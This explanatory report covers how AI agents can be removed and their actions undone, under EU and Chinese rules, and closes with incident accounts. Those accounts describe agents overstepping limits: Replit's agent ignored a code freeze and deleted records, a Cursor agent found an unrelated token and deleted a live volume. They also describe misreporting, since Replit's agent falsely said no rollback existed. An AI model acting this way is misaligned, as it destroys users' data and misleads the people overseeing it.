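The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network and that companies of any size supply commercially in the EU. It also covers remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs for one of its functions, so it could apply to an agent's memory on the provider's servers. The Act's main duties do not cover non-commercial open-source software, so they may not apply to OpenClaw.

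Those duties apply from 11 December 2027. A product already on the market by then has to meet them only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it later.

Users must be able to "securely and easily remove on a permanent basis all data and settings", according to the text in Prighter's *Annex I*. This requirement should cover an agent's memory, task ledger and schedules. It is less clear whether it covers access tokens, which only the outside service can cancel.

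Annex II of the act requires the manufacturer to explain how to decommission the product securely and remove the user's data. *Secure Software Decommissioning and Data Removal*, a guide for developers, suggests that the explanation include deregistering from services and, for developer tools, revoking API keys, the credentials one program uses to log in to another. An agent's provider should likewise explain how to revoke the agent's tokens. The manufacturer only has to provide instructions, which the user must then carry out.

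Annex I also requires products to record relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it, and to let users opt out. An agent's activity record could help with rollback, so the provider should offer to save a copy before the user erases everything.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. They can then have the data erased unless the company has another legal ground for using it or an exception applies, such as a legal duty to keep it.

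### Copilot, Recall and agents in Windows

Microsoft's general assistant, Copilot, is an ordinary app in Windows 11. A user can uninstall it from the list of installed apps, and an administrator can remove it from all of an organisation's computers. Removing the app does not delete the conversations in the user's Microsoft account or remove the separate Copilot functions in programs such as Word and the Edge browser.

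Removal may not be permanent either. Microsoft's guidance for administrators describes a rule that blocks the app from being reinstalled, but few home users would know how to set it up. In autumn 2025, Microsoft also began automatically installing a related app, Microsoft 365 Copilot, on computers with its office programs. It exempted the European Economic Area, and EU law is a likely reason.

Windows Recall takes regular snapshots of the screen on some newer computers so that the user can search for things she has seen. It is off until she turns it on. She can delete the snapshots or remove the component through Windows' optional features list. If an administrator forbids Recall, Windows removes the component and deletes the stored snapshots after a restart. This is a good model for removing an agent, because one decision removes both the program and the data it collected.

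In late 2025, Microsoft began testing features that let an agent work in a separate Windows session, under its own account, with access to folders such as Documents and Downloads. The features are off by default. Only an administrator can turn them on, which enables them for everyone who uses the computer. Turning them off with the same setting doesn't uninstall them or restore files that an agent has changed.

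The GNU Project's *Proprietary Interference*, a list of complaints from a group that promotes free software, argues that any limits a Windows 11 user sets are "no more than requests", because Microsoft can change the system remotely. The same is true of most software that updates itself, and updates also close security holes. But an owner who turns off an AI feature depends on Microsoft to respect her decision in every later version. A legal duty to respect it would protect her more than the setting does.

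### Gemini on Android

Many Android owners never chose to install Gemini. Clubic's *L’Europe veut ouvrir Android aux IA concurrentes de Google* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Google finished replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on more than two billion phones.

Owners who downloaded Gemini themselves can uninstall it like any other app, but Google's pre-installed apps are harder to remove. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 and several digital rights groups told the Commission in *Complaint against Alphabet Inc. regarding its compliance with Art 6(3) and 13(4)* (2025) that Android lets users disable these apps but not uninstall them. Alphabet is Google's parent company. When the groups tested disabling an app, it hid the icon and removed some updates, but left the whole app in the system partition, the part of the phone's storage that holds the operating system. They could turn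 a disabled app on again and run it without an internet connection, so the phone had not needed to download any code.

Alphabet claimed that disabling an app leaves only "remnants of the code" on the phone and that users would notice no difference. One of Google's legal directors said that six disabled apps, including Chrome, Gmail and Maps, took up less than 570 MB in total.

Disabling an app is also harder than uninstalling one. The owner can uninstall most apps by holding down the icon and dragging it to a field marked "Uninstall". To disable one of Google's own apps, she has to find it in the phone's settings, where she sees a warning that "Android and other apps may no longer function as intended".

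ARTICLE 19 and the other groups seem to be right about the law, because an app that can be turned back on without a download is still installed in any ordinary sense of the word. But for an owner worried about what an assistant might do, disabling is more useful than their complaint suggests. Android doesn't run a disabled app, so disabling stops the app on that phone, although anyone who can open the phone's settings can re-enable it.

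Disabling Gemini also leaves the owner's data on Google's servers. The Gemini privacy notice has allowed Google to keep conversations for up to 72 hours even when the user has turned off activity history, and to keep conversations that human reviewers have read for up to three years. Deleting the app doesn't shorten either period.

Gemini Nano, the model that Chrome downloaded again after a reporter deleted it, raises a similar problem on phones. FSFE's *DMA* (2026), a statement by the Free Software Foundation Europe, cites reports that Android devices silently install AI models of several gigabytes that owners can't remove. The group, which had joined the earlier complaint, asked the Commission to let users fully remove built-in AI components and recover the storage space. Under its proposal, companies would need the user's explicit consent to reinstall, reactivate or update a component.

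The demand about reinstalling is reasonable and would have helped the Chrome user. Removed components don't need updates, but the demand about updates goes too far if it also covers components still in use, because an owner who ignores the request would be left with an unpatched security flaw.

### Firefox's AI controls

Mozilla's Firefox browser has had a page of AI controls since version 148, released in February 2026. A single switch blocks its AI features, including future ones. Users can also block individual features, such as translation or the sidebar chatbot. Mozilla promises that updates will not reset these choices. Blocking a feature that runs a model on the user's computer also deletes the downloaded model.

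The switch doesn't remove the code for these features from the browser, and it doesn't affect add-ons from other developers or conversations that a chatbot company has stored. But for most users, a lasting block is more useful than uninstalling features that the next update restores. Mozilla offers the switch even though it isn't a gatekeeper and the Digital Markets Act doesn't require it, which makes it harder for larger companies to claim that a lasting off switch is impractical.

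### The Commission's 2026 decision on assistants

The Commission's main decision on AI assistants under the act, issued on 16 July 2026, ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing assistants free of charge. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that Article 6(7) entitles other companies to the same access to the operating system as Google's own services. Google must comply in Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest, but it has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

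The decision doesn't address whether users can uninstall Gemini, and it doesn't find that Google broke the law. The European Commission (2026) notes in its press release that such proceedings specify what a gatekeeper must do and can't lead to a fine.

The decision will allow many more agents on phones. An assistant will be able to open a shopping list in a hidden window, read it and order each item from a supermarket's app while the phone's owner does something else. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) adds that approved assistants will be able to draft email in Gmail, read and send text messages, and make phone calls.

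Google may restrict five of the most sensitive features, including control of other apps, to assistants that independent bodies have certified as meeting privacy and security standards. According to The Hacker News, Google can't revoke a certificate, but it can withdraw its approval of the body that issued it. Google may therefore be slow to cut off a certified assistant that starts deleting people's messages, and owners will have to withdraw their consent or uninstall it themselves.

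The other six features need no certificate. One of them is background execution, which lets an app keep working while the phone's screen is off. An owner is least likely to notice a misbehaving agent then, so there is a strong case for stricter rules on this feature. Google can ask the Commission to move a feature to the restricted list if it shows good cause.

Google has to publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May. Google could include a test in which the owner withdraws consent during a task and the assistant must end all its background work, including anything it has started on a server. Such a test would fit the purpose of the certificates and would have to apply equally to every assistant.

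Some critics don't want Google to have any part in certifying assistants. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that certification returns to Google some of the discretion that the Commission's April draft had removed. Google does compete with the companies that will need certificates, so the terms should be objective and someone other than Google should do the testing. But certification should stay, because without it there would be no check on an assistant before it gains control of other apps.

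### When an assistant is an application and when it is part of the system

The act defines an operating system as system software that controls basic functions and enables applications to run, and an application as "any digital product or service that runs on an operating system". Whether Article 6(3) covers an assistant therefore depends first on whether the assistant runs on the operating system or is part of it. If it runs on the system, the gatekeeper can refuse to let users remove it only if the assistant meets both conditions of the exception.

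An assistant such as Gemini has several components, and the answer isn't the same for all of them:

| Component | Application or part of Android? | Does the phone need it to work? | Can third parties supply one? | Must users be able to uninstall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Gemini app | Application | No | Yes, rival assistants exist | Yes |
| Gemini Nano, the model on the phone | Part of Android, in the Commission's view | No | Yes, other models can do similar work | Disputed |
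| Computer Control, which operates other apps | Part of Android | No | Not without the system's help | Probably not, but an off switch is possible |

The Gemini app is the easiest case. Phones worked without it before 2026, so it is hard to call it essential. Google also offers Gemini on other systems, and MacRumors' *Google's Gemini Can Now Control Apps on Your Mac* (November 2026) reports that the Mac version can now use apps, files and websites in the background. If Gemini can do this as a separate program on a Mac, Google can't easily claim that it must be inseparable from Android.

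Google's case for making Gemini permanent weakens as rival assistants gain access to the phone. Google could argue that rivals can't offer an equivalent assistant because only Gemini has deep access. This was partly true in early 2026, when the Commission found that many key features were almost exclusively available to Gemini. But Google created that limit itself, and the July decision requires it to remove the limit by August 2027.

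Gemini Nano is the hard case for Article 6(3). The Commission describes the Gemini Nano models as part of the designated operating system, which helps rivals because it means Google must let them use the models. But this description could hurt device owners, because Google can argue that a model that is part of the system isn't an application and that Article 6(3) therefore doesn't apply.

If being part of the operating system exempted a program from the uninstall rule, a gatekeeper could make any program permanent by moving it into the system. The EU has dealt with a similar argument before, in its earlier case against Microsoft. ARTICLE 19 and its partners point out that the Commission successfully relied on the existence of competing products to show that software bundled with Windows was separate from it. A similar test would suit AI models. If the phone works without the model and other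 companies can supply one, the owner should be able to delete it, even if the gatekeeper calls it part of the system.

Computer Control is different because it needs powers that only the operating system can grant, such as permission to press buttons in another company's app. Uninstalling it may not be practical, but a switch that denies these powers to every assistant would give the owner nearly the same protection.

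*Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, objected that AI services are distinct from the Android operating system, so the Commission had no grounds for opening Android to promote competition between them. If that is correct, Gemini is an application that Google must let users uninstall, and gatekeepers and their supporters can't also argue that it is part of the operating system.

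### The case for integration

Google and Apple defend integration mainly on privacy and security grounds. According to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026), Google warned that the July decision could undermine "vital privacy and security guardrails for millions of Europeans". Apple claimed that the act would force it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device" and decided not to offer its new Siri AI in the EU when iOS 27 launched. It had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would let other assistants safely use the same functions as Siri. The Commission says Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU standards and instead asked for a blanket exemption.

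Letting owners delete Gemini or Siri gives no one else access to their phones, and it removes one program that an attacker could misuse. The companies' concern about access is a valid argument only against admitting other companies' assistants. An assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do great damage if it is badly made or an attacker controls it, and a company that builds both the assistant and the system can test them together.

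Shared use is a better reason to restrict removal. One copy of Gemini Nano can summarise text or recognise speech for many apps, and it works offline without sending the owner's words to a server. If she deletes it, those apps may lose functions or switch to a remote model, which could be worse for her privacy. She may still want to delete it. The phone could list the apps that use the model and what each would lose, which would be fairer than Android's general warning that something may stop working.

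Google's competition counsel, quoted by Clubic, argues that Android is already "open by design" because users can download any AI app. ITIF adds that Perplexity, a rival AI company, has its app pre-installed on Samsung phones, with its own wake phrase. Critics reply that an app on the phone can't compete if only Gemini can read the screen and act in other apps. The think tank Bruegel (2026) argues that because most people carry only one mobile device, a company without full access to it can't properly serve them. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also considers ending Google's exclusive access essential for consumer choice.

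The critics have the stronger argument on competition, but winning it would do little for an owner who wants no assistant at all. She needs to be able to remove the one she has and keep it from returning, which a choice between five assistants doesn't let her do.

### Assistants from companies that are not gatekeepers

ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out that a company offering only an AI assistant can become a gatekeeper only if the assistant fits one of the act's existing categories. One category, "virtual assistants", covers software that processes requests and gives access to other services, which is broad enough to include most agents. The Open Markets Institute wants the Commission to designate the dominant AI assistants under this category. Designation would require a choice of assistants on first use, but the duty to allow uninstallation would still apply only to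 operating systems.

Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that the Commission's 2026 review of the Digital Markets Act left the list of categories unchanged and did not add generative AI. In August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, as its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced, but the Digital Services Act has no uninstallation duty. If ChatGPT became the most popular agent on European phones, Google would have to let Android users delete the app, but Article 6(3) would not require OpenAI to end the tasks still running on its own servers.

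## OpenClaw in China: paid removal and the official rules that followed

OpenClaw isn't preinstalled on phones or computers, so users don't need anyone's permission to delete it. But in March 2026, some users in China paid strangers to remove it. Chinese authorities issued several warnings about the program that month and published a national policy on AI agents in May.

### The trade in removals

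At first, people in China paid to have OpenClaw installed. In mid-March, China had 85,000 active copies, compared with 48,900 in the United States, according to a count cited in *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026), by the American think tank CFR. A programmer in Beijing who installed it for others had more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders within weeks.

Sellers then began offering removal on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* (Cao and Jiang) describes a Shanghai seller called "mojito lime water", who charged 299 yuan (about $44) and had completed more than ten transactions. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* mentions listings as high as $87. Some sellers promised to remove leftover files and possible viruses, and others offered home visits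 for a higher fee. Users of the social network RedNote also posted free instructions.

Nobody seems to have measured the size of this market. One seller's total of more than ten sales is small compared with 7,000 installation orders. Cao and Jiang found that "uninstall OpenClaw" was a trending search on Xianyu, but people may have searched for it out of curiosity. It is also unclear how well the removals worked, because customers who can't remove the program themselves would struggle to check what is left. OpenClaw's uninstaller runs from the command line, which people who paid for installation may never have used.

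### Orders to state bodies and banks

Government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, received internal notices telling staff not to install OpenClaw on work computers, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by The Online Citizen. Two government bodies didn't answer questions about the notices. Some notices covered personal phones on company networks, and one person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required staff to get approval before installing OpenClaw.

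Several agencies also had to report existing installations to their superiors, who could arrange security checks and possible removal. Requiring reports is better than just telling people to delete the program. An employee who deletes it in a hurry may leave behind a working token for the bank's mail system, and an administrator who never knew about the agent has no reason to revoke that token. However, a ban gives staff a reason to delete the agent quietly, so an employer that wants honest reports should promise not to punish people who make them.

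### What a complete removal involves

No single command removes everything. The most thorough option in OpenClaw's uninstaller deletes the background service, the stored state, the workspace and the Mac app, but leaves the command-line program. A full removal has to deal with all of these:

| What may remain | Where it is | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Background service | The operating system's list of services | OpenClaw's uninstaller, or by hand if the program is already gone |
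| Settings and stored state, possibly with readable keys and chats | A folder for each profile | Delete every folder |
| Settings file in a custom location | Wherever the user put it | Delete it by hand |
| The agent's working files | The workspace folder | OpenClaw's uninstaller, or by hand |
| Command-line program | The folder of the tool that installed it | Uninstall it with the same tool |
| Add-ons that are separate programs | Elsewhere on the computer | Uninstall each one |
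| Backups | Wherever the user saved them | Delete them by hand |
| Tokens and keys for outside services | Other companies' servers, which still accept them | Revoke them at each service |

OpenClaw's manual uninstall instructions list deleting the workspace as a separate, optional step. But the workspace is inside the state folder by default, so the command that deletes the state also deletes the workspace. A user who wants to keep the agent's files should copy them first. OpenClaw recommends making a backup before uninstalling if the user may want the state back. If the backup contains keys, the user will have to clean it up too.

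Deleting files doesn't cancel a token, because the outside service still accepts any other copy of it. Remote OpenClaw's *How to Uninstall OpenClaw Completely*, a third-party guide, therefore lists revoking tokens as a separate step after the uninstall command.

An intruder may well have copied an OpenClaw user's API keys, and could go on using them after the user wipes the computer. According to Cui (2026) in China Daily, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned on 13 March that many installations were open to the internet, that remote access required no authentication, and that API keys and chat records might be stored as readable text. The centre blamed default settings. OpenClaw's documentation describes a default that accepts control connections only from the same computer, so the exposed installations may have been older versions or ones that somebody had reconfigured.

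Someone paid to remove OpenClaw can read the keys too, so the customer should revoke them before giving that person access to the computer.

### The industry's checklist

In April, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released a guide to OpenClaw and similar agents, which Tencent, Baidu and Huawei helped to write. The guide (AIIA, 2026) advises users to list every credential before retiring an agent, including keys for the model, tokens for messaging services and other applications, and the addresses to which outside services send data. It then advises them to revoke each credential on the relevant service and test that it no longer works, for instance by trying an old key. OpenClaw's removal steps contain no such test, although testing is the only way for an owner to know that the agent's access has ended.

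Under the guide, providers should also supply a removal tool or instructions. Removal should leave no running process, open network port or background task, and providers should delete any cloud servers and backups they created for the customer. If the tool can't withdraw a permission at another company, the provider should explain step by step how to withdraw it.

AIIA counts businesses as providers if they supply technical services for OpenClaw or develop agents like it. The Beijing programmer's firm would probably qualify, so under the guide it should help its customers with removal rather than leave them to find someone on Xianyu.

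For emergencies, AIIA advises users to appoint a security administrator and decide in advance the order in which to stop the agent, disable its credentials and isolate the machines it runs on. It gives much less advice on rollback, saying that providers should be able to return the software or the model to an earlier version. Doing so would not restore files the agent had deleted. The guide relies on a person to confirm actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting important files or transferring money, before the agent takes them.

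### Official warnings in March

The industry ministry's vulnerability database had already warned in early February that badly configured copies of OpenClaw were open to attack. On 11 March it issued "six dos and six don'ts". Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) lists recommendations to use official updates, limit exposure to the internet, grant as few permissions as possible and take care with add-on marketplaces. These precautions are for running the agent, but granting it fewer permissions also leaves fewer tokens to revoke when it is removed.

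On 22 March, CNCERT, the national centre for responding to network emergencies, published longer guidelines with the Cyberspace Security Association of China. MLex's *China issues detailed AI agent OpenClaw guidance as regulators deepen intervention* (2026) says they give separate advice to users, companies, cloud providers and developers. According to Cui, the guidelines advise individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device, or in a virtual machine or container that separates it from the rest of the computer. They also advise against running it with administrator rights or letting it handle sensitive personal data.

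The guidelines recommend isolation for security, but it also makes removal much easier. A user who deletes the virtual machine also deletes the background service, the files and the local copies of the keys, though she must still revoke the keys at each outside service. However, an agent without access to personal data can't do many of the jobs people want it for, such as managing their mail.

The alert of 13 March had also warned that OpenClaw might ignore its user's instructions or delete data, as Yue's agent did. Isolation limits how much an agent can destroy on the computer, but an agent with a token can still delete mail on a server.

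### The national policy of 8 May

On 8 May, China's internet regulator, its economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) contains a full English translation. The policy divides an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the "ultimate decision-making authority" over them. The agent must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

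The Opinions don't assign particular actions to these tiers. For a mail agent, deleting a whole mailbox might be reserved for the user, replying to strangers might require the user's approval, and sorting newsletters might be left to the agent. If providers decide this themselves, one could put deletion in the third tier and satisfy the wording, even though its agent could then empty an inbox without asking.

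In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide where companies may use agents, and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the policy relies on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. OpenClaw on a home computer would normally belong to the second group.

A recall would also be hard to apply to a program like OpenClaw, because its code is public and people run it on their own machines. Regulators could order Chinese cloud companies to withdraw their ready-made versions, but no company could switch off every private copy. For a recall to work, owners would have to follow the removal steps that some of them were paying for in March.

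The policy also calls for research and development of tools to detect, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. "Recover" could mean restoring either the agent or the systems it changed.

In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official gave privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as reasons for acting. The official also cited a national target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar applications by 2027, which may explain why the government chose light rules for ordinary agents.

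### The TC260 guideline of 1 July

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a draft guideline on 31 March. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* describes it as covering OpenClaw-type agents. Consultation closed on 15 April, and the committee issued the final version on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). The final version's title refers to intelligent agents in general. According to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, the guideline is for individuals as well as organisations and covers decommissioning.

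Under the guideline, as summarised in MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026), users should assess an agent's security before using it, strengthen its settings before deployment and strictly control its permissions throughout. When they retire the agent, they should securely erase all its data.

Secure erasure would remove the readable keys and chats from an old laptop, but it would not revoke a token at an email provider. A user who took "all data" literally would also erase the log she might need for a rollback. AIIA's guide handles that problem better by advising users to export the data they need before removal and to keep important logs for at least six months.

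### Later measures

In July, China's national standards authority approved a project to develop a mandatory standard on the basic security of agents, as 宜 (2026) reported in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*. The standard will cover agents offered to the public. Its drafters, who include China Mobile and CNCERT, are supposed to turn general safety principles into testable requirements. Regulators could then use the standard to decide which products may enter the market.

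In November, the industry ministry published an explanation of a new notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规* reports that manufacturers must test how the agent works with the device before the device gets network approval. They must also submit a plan to the ministry before updating the agent. An agent may operate an app only with the developer's declared consent. None of the notice's four main tasks is to let the device's owner delete the agent, so app developers gain a clearer power over the agent than the owner does.

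Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, signed a convention on agents on 4 November. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) describes it as self-regulatory. It calls for "circuit breakers" that activate when an agent behaves abnormally, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). It also promises users final control over "important matters". The May policy gives them authority over all autonomous actions, so the convention is narrower and could let a company exclude actions it considers unimportant, such as deleting old mail.

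Enforcement has so far concerned other matters. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties against apps that broke the rules on labelling AI content. In July, rules on humanlike AI led ByteDance and Alibaba to withdraw agents that users had created on Doubao and Qwen (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). The companies could withdraw these agents centrally because they were companions hosted on the companies' own platforms. Users had not asked for this, and some presumably wanted to keep their agents.

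### Which texts are binding

Most of the Chinese texts on agents are advice. MLex writes that the TC260 guideline "requires" certain steps, but it belongs to a series that doesn't create legal duties. The preface to another guide in the series, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), describes these guides as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance. The texts differ in force as follows:

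| Text | Force | What it offers someone who wants to stop or remove an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notices at state bodies and banks, March | Binding on staff | Possible removal by the employer |
| Vulnerability database and CNCERT advice, March | Advisory | Isolation, which makes removal easier |
| AIIA guide, April | Advisory | A removal tool and a test of revoked credentials |
| Implementation Opinions, May | Government policy | The final say over the agent's actions |
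| TC260 guideline, July | Advisory | Secure erasure of data |
| Notice on devices with preinstalled agents, November | Binding on manufacturers that need network approval | Official review of updates to the agent |
| Industry convention, November | Voluntary | Circuit breakers and control over important matters |
| Mandatory security standard | Binding once issued | Not yet settled |

Advice can still have legal effects. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* (2026), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, calls the May Opinions a policy document and bases liability on existing law on data, contracts and civil wrongs. It says a company with no emergency way to disable compromised components may have breached its duty to manage security reasonably. A court deciding what was reasonable could look at the TC260 and AIIA guides, and a company that had ignored both would be in a weak position.

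### A final say and a right to removal

The May policy gives users the final say over what an agent does, but not an enforceable right to remove it. The Opinions don't specify who must guarantee that final say, by when, or where a user can complain. The final say also doesn't extend to what remains after the agent has stopped. If a user rejects every action her agent proposes, she has had the final say, but the agent's token still works and its memory still contains her mail.

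The policy's phrase "ultimate decision-making authority" can also be read more generously. A user doesn't approve the decisions an agent makes alone, but she could still exercise authority over them by setting limits beforehand, interrupting the agent while it works, or reversing its actions later. On this reading, providers would have to build a way to stop the agent and, where possible, to undo what it did. This is a sound argument for what the policy should mean, but a user can't take it to a regulator and demand that her provider comply.

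China's Personal Information Protection Law comes closer to an enforceable right because it is binding and lets people withdraw consent and ask a company to delete their personal data. This would help with conversations stored on a provider's server, but less with a copy of OpenClaw on the owner's computer, where there may be no company to ask. The law doesn't require anyone to supply a working uninstaller.

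According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that fears of losing control over agents are overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or shut it down. A company with trained administrators may be able to do this, but some of the people who bought removals on Xianyu apparently couldn't do it on their own computers.

The mandatory standard would be a good place for a right to removal, because its drafters are supposed to write requirements that a laboratory can test. A tester could connect an agent to a mail account, schedule a task, run the uninstaller and restart the computer. The agent would fail if the task still ran or the mail host still accepted the old token. A provider of a ready-made agent could build an uninstaller that passes, so owners wouldn't have to pay 299 yuan for a removal they can't check.

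## Deleted databases and the methods for undoing an agent's actions

A user can recover what a removed agent deleted only if someone kept a copy of the earlier state and the user can find it. AI coding agents deleted one company's live database in July 2025 and another's in April 2026. Both companies got their data back, although both agents had described the loss as permanent.

### Replit's agent and Jason Lemkin's database

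Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit. Users of this service describe an app in everyday language, and an agent writes and runs the code. According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that the agent could run destructive commands on a single database that Replit used for both testing and the live app. Lemkin had assumed they had separate databases.

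He had also declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody may change the live system. By SaaStr's account, he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only text in a chat, and Replit had no way to enforce it. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It later wrote that it had "panicked" (SFist, 2025). Like the apology from Yue's mail agent, this was a reply to a complaint and is poor evidence of the cause.

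The agent then falsely told Lemkin that no rollback was possible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and recovered his data. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it had no good basis for any answer about recovery.

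Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. Within 72 hours he announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent restricted to the development one by default. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation, and began work on a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation was still in beta and would reach all users within weeks. The agent's sessions now connect to the development database, and the published app connects to the live one.

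The separation is the most useful of these changes because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. But developers eventually have to apply their changes to the live system, where a faulty change to the database's structure can still destroy data.

### PocketOS and a token meant for web domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, describes an incident on Friday 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a test version of the system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

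Nobody had given the agent a token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deleting a volume with live data. The agent deleted the volume with a single request in nine seconds. Railway didn't require confirmation, and deleting the volume also deleted its backups.

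When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. It also called deleting a database volume the most "irreversible action possible". Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. His newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

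Railway eventually recovered the database. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for the company, reports that the customer has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site even if a customer hasn't set up any, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

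Crane claims that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or project, and that this one covered the whole account, but he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, a customer who wanted to manage domain names got a token that could also delete his business's data.

Railway already had an undo function when this happened. Someone who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo it, but when an agent or other program sent the same command through the API, Railway's interface for other software, Railway deleted the volume immediately. The company has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions too, and it now also delays the deletion of backups.

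Stopping an agent is little help against deletions this fast. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Even if Crane had been watching and had a perfect stop button, nine seconds would hardly have been enough to understand what was happening and press it.

### Backups that an agent can't delete

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. Crane's complaint about Railway was that a backup stored in the same volume as the data disappears when the volume does. To find out whether an agent can delete the backups, an administrator can list every credential it could use and what each one can delete. The list has to include credentials nobody meant the agent to have, such as the token the PocketOS agent found and used. On a laptop, that means every password and key in a file the agent can open.

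One solution is to keep the backups under a separate account. The live system gets a credential that can add new copies but can't alter or delete old ones, and the administrator keeps the credential that can delete them somewhere else. Another is to have the backup service fetch the data with read-only access, so that the live system has no credential for the backups. An agent with full control of the live system could then spoil the next backup but not the earlier ones.

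The owner also has to be able to reach the backup. Neither the agent nor Crane could reach the copies Railway kept at another site, so Crane had to wait for the company. He argues that hosting companies should publish how quickly they will recover a customer's data. A button that lets owners restore the data themselves would be even better.

Some backups turn out not to work. *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) describes how GitLab, which hosts software code, lost its live database in January 2017 while an engineer was clearing a data directory to rebuild a second copy of the database. No AI was involved. Several of GitLab's backup systems proved unusable, and the company recovered using a six-hour-old snapshot in its staging system. An organisation can find out in advance whether a backup works only by restoring it to a spare machine and checking the result.

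### How the main methods work

A snapshot preserves the state of a disk or database at one moment. Many systems use copy-on-write, which leaves the existing blocks of data in place and writes later changes elsewhere. To restore the snapshot, the system goes back to the old blocks. This is fast, and the snapshot takes up extra space only for data that has changed.

Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that cover an app's code, files, conversation with the agent and connected databases. The code and databases are saved together because an old version of the code may not work with a newer database. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, suggests saving a database snapshot every time an agent modifies the app. A snapshot doesn't include data added after it was taken. If a shop takes one at noon and an agent deletes the database at 4 pm, restoring the snapshot loses four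 hours of orders.

A transaction log can recover the orders placed after the noon copy. Many databases write every change to a log before applying it, so an engineer can load the noon copy and replay the log up to just before the deletion. Neon typically keeps up to seven days of this history and can return a database to any moment within that period. But the engineer has to know when the damage began, which is easy if the whole database disappears at 4 pm and much harder if an agent has been changing one address in fifty for a week.

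Databases also have a "rollback" command, but it only cancels changes that a program hasn't yet made final. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a database tool for agents that made each change final before reporting back, so a rollback command sent afterwards had nothing to cancel.

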